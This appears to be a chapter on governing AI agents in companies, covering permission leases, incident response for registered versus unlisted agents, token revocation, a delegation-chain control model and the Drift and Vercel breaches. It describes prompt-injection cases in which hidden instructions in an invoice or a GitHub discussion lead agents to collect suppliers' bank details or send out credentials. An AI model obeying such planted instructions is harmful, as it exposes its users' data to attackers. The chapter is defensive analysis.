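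If a person has to approve each renewal, the company is holding the same review in smaller pieces. The coding agent's users approved 93% of its permission prompts, and people may approve renewals just as readily. Expiry can also interrupt important work. If the agent's access to orders expired during the year-end rush, the department would probably ask for a much longer term next time.

Somebody also has to decide which permissions an agent may request and for how long, and those rules can become outdated too. Expiry can replace much of the routine work of removing permissions, but a person still needs to review the rules and any permissions the company keeps renewing. The payment card standard's review requirements also apply to accounts whose permissions expire.

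Leases work best for access that is powerful or rarely needed. If the permission to read the contracts archive had lasted one day, it would have ended on 10 July, weeks before the review in late August. The agent uses the invoice mailbox every day, so its lease on that access could last for months. Renewing it daily would add work, and the manager would learn nothing new.

Expiry would not have stopped the copy of the invoice script on the colleague's laptop, though. The token expired every evening, but the colleague signed in to the payments system each morning for other work and pasted the new token into the script.

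## Responding to an incident when the agent involved was not listed

Some companies discover an unlisted agent only when it does something wrong. Suppose nobody found the invoice agent, and it still runs on the analyst's laptop with the analyst's token. An invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to collect suppliers' bank details, and the agent starts reading supplier records and old orders at two calls a second.

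The company's responders have to notice the problem, identify the actor, find everything it could reach, stop it, revoke its credentials, repair the damage and register the agent. We can see what a registry entry contributes by considering the same attack on the registered invoice agent, which is also allowed to read supplier records and orders.

### From the first alert to the registry entry

If the payments system sends an alert when an account reads more than 100 records in a day, both versions of the agent trigger it within a minute. Somebody then has to decide whether the alert matters. The registered agent normally makes a couple of hundred calls a day, so thousands in one morning cannot be routine. The analyst, however, reads supplier records as part of the job and might be preparing an export for the auditors, so the log looks legitimate. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that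 this can delay detection.

Responders can identify the registered agent quickly. The log shows its certificate, and the registry entry lists its purpose, its owner and a deputy to call if the owner is away. For the unlisted script, the log leads to the analyst, and responders have to consider whether the analyst is stealing data or somebody has stolen the analyst's password. The sign-in was normal, and the analyst, who has been in a meeting since nine, truthfully denies opening any supplier records. Responders find the script only when somebody checks what is running on the laptop.

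Responders then need to know what else the agent could have accessed. For the registered agent, they can start with the permissions, tools and credentials listed in its registry entry, though they still have to check that list against the real systems. For the script, they have to start with everything the analyst can open and add any keys stored on the laptop.

Responders also have to find out whether other agents have the same problem. Columbus describes a CrowdStrike demonstration in which an engineer's coding agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion. The discussion contained a hidden instruction to load a malicious skill (a package of instructions for an agent) and send out the engineer's cloud credentials. CrowdStrike's software blocked the attempt, and a single query then found 12 agents that had used the same skill. The software had blocked every attempt, so no credentials left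 any machine. This was a controlled demonstration by the vendor, but it shows why a record of what each agent has loaded is useful, since without one responders would have to examine the machines one by one. The query can find agents only on machines that run CrowdStrike's software.

The company can stop the registered agent by suspending its identity. To stop the script, the company should disconnect the laptop from the network, because signing the analyst out works only until the analyst pastes in a new token. Before disconnecting it, responders should try to save the script's exchanges with the model, which may exist only in the laptop's memory and may show which invoice contained the instruction.

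The next step is to revoke credentials. The registry entry records which certificate the registered agent uses and where the company keeps its key for the model provider. For the script, somebody has to read the code and search the laptop for every password and key it could have used.

Repair depends on separating the agent's actions from everyone else's. If a registered agent also drafted payments that morning, responders can list its drafts from the log and check each one. If the agent was an unlisted script, its payments are mixed with the analyst's own in the analyst's log, and the analyst may have to go through them from memory. The company can't undo the exposure of bank details, so it has to warn the suppliers. It also has to remove the malicious invoice from the mailbox, or the agent may read it again after a restart.

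Finally, the company reviews the registered agent's entry and tightens its limits. It also adds the script to the inventory and has to decide whether to approve, replace or retire it.

### Fifteen minutes or eight hours

The table gives an illustrative timeline for both versions. All the times are assumptions, chosen to show how the delays add up.

| Step | Registered agent | Unlisted script |
|---|---|---|
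| Notice the problem | 5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Identify the actor | 1 minute | 5 hours |
| Find what it could reach | 4 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Stop it | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Total | 15 minutes | 8 hours |
| Calls made by then | 1,800 | 57,600 |

Identifying the actor accounts for nearly two-thirds of the extra time. During those five hours the script makes 36,000 calls, 20 times as many as the registered agent makes in the whole incident.

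The responders could have disconnected the laptop before investigating, though. If they had done so ten minutes after taking the alert seriously, the script would have stopped after 40 minutes and 4,800 calls. The investigation would still have taken hours, but the script would have done no more damage in the meantime. People hesitate to cut off a colleague over an ambiguous alert, so a company should decide beforehand which alerts justify it.

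A limit at the payments system would have helped even more. If no account could read more than 500 supplier records and orders a day without approval, both versions would have stopped after 250 seconds. The limit works even if nobody knows the script exists. But it also hinders an employee preparing an export for the auditors, and it doesn't stop an attacker who reads 499 records a day.

### Why revoking access takes longer than it looks

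Cancelling a token does not always stop it from working, because many services check only that a token has a valid signature and has not expired. They do not contact the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. A Microsoft Entra access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes by default. At two calls a second, an agent with a fresh 90-minute token could make another 10,800 calls after an administrator disables its account.

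Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account or cancels its sessions, Entra notifies participating services, which then refuse the token even if it has not expired. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to arrive, enough time for this agent to make another 1,800 calls. Because Entra no longer has to rely on expiry, tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours. Both the service and the program that calls it have to support the feature. A payments system from another supplier may not, in which case the company has to block the account in that system.

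Short-lived access tokens often come with a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without the user signing in again. Agarwal (2026) explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* that when a user connects an outside application to a Google account, the application stores both kinds of token on its own server. The tokens stay there even after the user stops using the application, and anyone who breaks into the server can take them.

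Keys are easy to copy, and deleting one copy doesn't disable the others. After an intrusion in April 2026, Vercel (2026), which hosts websites and applications, warned customers that deleting their projects or even their accounts would not protect them, because stolen keys could still open their other systems. Customers first had to rotate the keys, which means issuing new ones and canceling the old. Every program that uses an old key then needs the new one. If five programs share a key and the company knows of only four, canceling the old key breaks the fifth, and companies often delay the cancellation because they fear this.

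If the invoice agent has obtained a separate certificate for each of its sub-agents, cancelling its own certificate may not cancel theirs. The company can wait for the sub-agents' certificates to expire if they last five minutes, but if they last a day, it needs a record of every certificate issued on the agent's behalf.

### Restricting a whole delegation chain

Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a way to restrict the other agents in a chain when one of them is in trouble. Their model distinguishes between the most an agent may ever do under its delegation, *D*, and what it may do right now, *E*. No agent can receive more through a chain than every earlier step allowed. For each request, the policy decision point works out

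*E* = *D* ∩ *C* ∩ *K*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets. *C* contains the actions currently open to this branch of the work. A normal branch has no extra limits, a restricted branch has some, and a branch in "jail" may be able to do little more than read approved diagnostic material. *K* contains the actions that policy allows given the reported condition of the agent and of the agents above it in the chain.

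In their example, a user delegates work to agent A, which delegates part of it to B, which delegates part of that to C. Agent C is allowed to read and write a certain resource. A monitoring system then reports that A is behaving suspiciously. C's credential is still valid, but the policy considers A's condition when deciding on writes, so C can now only read. The decision point also refuses the write if the report on A's condition is missing or out of date.

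Restrictions can also pass up the chain. If C reads hostile text, the policy can restrict that branch and reassess what B does with C's results, while B's unrelated work continues. Suppose the invoice agent had started 40 sub-agents, one for each invoice. The sub-agent that read the hidden instruction could no longer draft a payment, but the other 39 could continue.

The paper's results are six worked cases and five properties that Khan and Syed derive from their definitions and assumptions. One property is that no change in an agent's reported condition can give it more than *D*. Another is that restricting one branch does not affect unrelated branches. They did not build or measure the system, so nobody knows how quickly it would contain an attack. They acknowledge that an ordinary policy engine could use the same information about the chain if somebody supplied it, and that showing an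 advantage over a well-configured engine would require a direct comparison.

They state explicitly that this is not revocation. The agents keep their credentials, which still work at any service that does not consult the decision point. The model also depends on another system to detect the problem, and it cannot recall an action already under way. Above all, it needs trustworthy records of who delegated what to whom. No such record includes the analyst's script. A warning about the script would count against the analyst, and the decision point would restrict the analyst's chain, including any registered agents the analyst had authorised.

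### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for websites, to steal data from the Salesforce accounts where companies using Drift kept their customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

The break-in had started months earlier. According to Salesloft, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attackers had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June. They later entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

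The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed timeline of what happened in its own Salesforce account.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August | The attacker logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential |
| 17 August | The attacker copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes |
| 20 August | Salesloft cancels Drift's connections to Salesforce for all customers |
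| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare widens its response, disabling the Drift account and removing Salesloft's software |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare reconnects other services with new credentials and continues searching the stolen text |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies affected customers |

Drift was a known agent at Cloudflare, which had chosen it and connected it to Salesforce, but Cloudflare did not know that somebody else was using Drift's access. It learned this 11 days after the first login and six days after the attacker had finished. Salesloft's revocation on 20 August cut off the stolen tokens, but the attacker had taken the support cases three days earlier.

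Cloudflare took another ten days to work out the consequences. Customers sometimes paste passwords and keys into support requests, so the stolen text could give access to systems unrelated to Drift. Cloudflare wrote software to search the text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them. A registry entry for Drift would have shown that the agent could read support cases, but probably not that the cases contained keys.

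The first revocation also missed some of Drift's other access. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the campaign, initially relayed Salesloft's view that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, eight days after the revocation, investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company could follow that advice quickly only if it had a list of everything it had connected to Drift.

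### An AI tool outside the company's list of suppliers

The 2026 intrusion at Vercel used access that belonged to a Context.ai consumer product, in which AI agents could work on documents and act in a user's other applications. Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when granting the product permissions.

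Trend Micro dates the start of the attack to about February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud environment, hired investigators, informed one customer and shut the environment down. It did not yet realise that the intruder had probably taken users' tokens. The shutdown did not cancel those tokens, and the intruder used one to get into a Vercel employee's account on Google Workspace, the company's email and document system. From that account, the intruder reached Vercel's internal systems and read settings in which customers had stored keys.

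Vercel disclosed the intrusion on 19 April, and Context.ai says it learned of the stolen tokens that day, partly from Vercel. Over the next few days Vercel widened its search of the logs, and on 22 April it reported a small number of additional compromised accounts. It declared all remediation complete on 16 October, 180 days after the disclosure, though the attacker did not necessarily have access for that long. Vercel's bulletin does not say when the company detected the intruder or revoked the token, so it is impossible to calculate how long either step took.

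Neither company explicitly says that Vercel's security team did not know about the tool. But Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* blames a "definition gap" that let an employee connect the product without Vercel ever treating its maker as a supplier. A search of consent records could have found the connection, and Vercel published the application's identifier so that other organisations could search their own records for it.

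A listing alone might not have prevented the attack, because Context.ai did not warn Vercel in March. But it would have given somebody a reason to question the outside tool's broad access, and to remove it when the product closed. Requiring approval for outside applications would have been more reliable, because an organisation can then block such access without knowing about the tool in advance. Context.ai says that Vercel's Google configuration apparently let the employee grant these permissions, though Context.ai has an interest in pointing this out.

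### Do poor inventories slow the response?

These two cases suggest that missing information delays a response, but they do not show how much of the delay comes from incomplete lists of agents. The largest body of evidence on response times is an annual study that the Ponemon Institute conducts for IBM. The latest edition (IBM, 2026) covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The breaches cost an average of $4.99 million.

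SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives an average of 247 days to deal with a breach, made up of 183 days to identify it and 64 to contain it. "Identify" here means discovering the breach, so the figures do not show how long responders then needed to work out which program was responsible.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that shadow AI appeared in 43% of security incidents, more than double the previous year's share. In the previous edition, IBM (2025) found that one in five organisations had suffered a breach due to shadow AI, and that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of it than at those with little or none. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports from the same 2025 study that incidents involving shadow AI added about $200,000 to the average cost, "likely because" they took longer to detect and contain.

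IBM's explanation is plausible and matches the invoice agent's timeline, but it is an interpretation of a correlation. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may also have smaller security teams, older systems or more data to lose, any of which could make a breach last longer and cost more. The rise to 43% may partly reflect how common unapproved AI has become, since a tool that most employees use will be present in many incidents it did not cause. Shadow AI also includes chatbots that have no access to company systems.

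The link between time and cost has a similar problem. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* puts the average cost at $5.65 million for breaches that lasted more than 200 days and $4.32 million for shorter ones. Delay probably does raise costs, but a complicated breach would take longer and cost more even if the responders made no mistakes.

Non-human identities are the accounts and credentials that belong to programs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) says these can be difficult to inventory and that fewer than half of organisations actively secure them. This is the closest the study comes to the question of inventories, and it does not compare response times between organisations with good and poor ones.

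The Australian Signals Directorate already advises organisations to rehearse their response to a compromised agent, and a company could use such rehearsals to test the effect itself. It could run ten exercises with harmless test agents, registering five at random and leaving the other five off the list. If responders took ten minutes to identify the registered agents and several hours to identify the others, the missing entry would probably be the cause, because chance alone decided which agents had one. Ten exercises would reveal only a large difference, such as the one in the invoice agent's timeline.

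### Shutting down an agent that others depend on

Responders can also act too quickly. Suppose the registered invoice agent reads thousands of records because the accounts manager asked it to check last year's invoices for duplicates. If the security team suspends it, suppliers wait for their money. A second agent that forecasts the company's cash from the draft payments also starts working with incomplete data, and there may be no record of that dependency.

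A rough calculation can help the team decide whether to stop the agent. If stopping it costs *S* an hour and a compromised agent causes *H* in damage an hour, stopping it is worthwhile when the chance of compromise exceeds *S*/*H*. With €2,000 an hour in disruption and €50,000 an hour in possible damage, the threshold is 4%, so the team should stop the agent on a fairly weak suspicion. If the agent were essential to closing the annual accounts and stopping it cost €40,000 an hour, the threshold would be 80%.

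The team can often restrict the agent instead of shutting it down or leaving it alone. For example, it could limit the invoice agent to suppliers with open invoices, which would end the mass reading but let payments continue. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends designing agents so that they can keep some of their functions when something fails and operators can roll them back to an earlier working version. Khan and Syed's branches serve the same purpose. But their rule of refusing a request when information is missing could stop legitimate work if the monitoring system went down.

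After the Drift theft, the companies involved chose broad shutdowns. Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, including those with no known problem, and then reconnected them one at a time with new credentials. SecurityWeek reports that Salesforce restored its connection with Salesloft on 7 September, 18 days after the tokens were cancelled. Cloudflare's caution was reasonable because the attacker had been looking for credentials to other systems, and nobody yet knew which ones the stolen text contained.

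A registry entry allows a narrower response if it also records which people, programs and agents use the agent's output and how to do the work without it. For the invoice agent, the entry could simply name the cash forecast and two colleagues who can enter urgent payments by hand. With the unlisted script, the security team would probably learn about the cash forecast only when somebody complained that its numbers were wrong.
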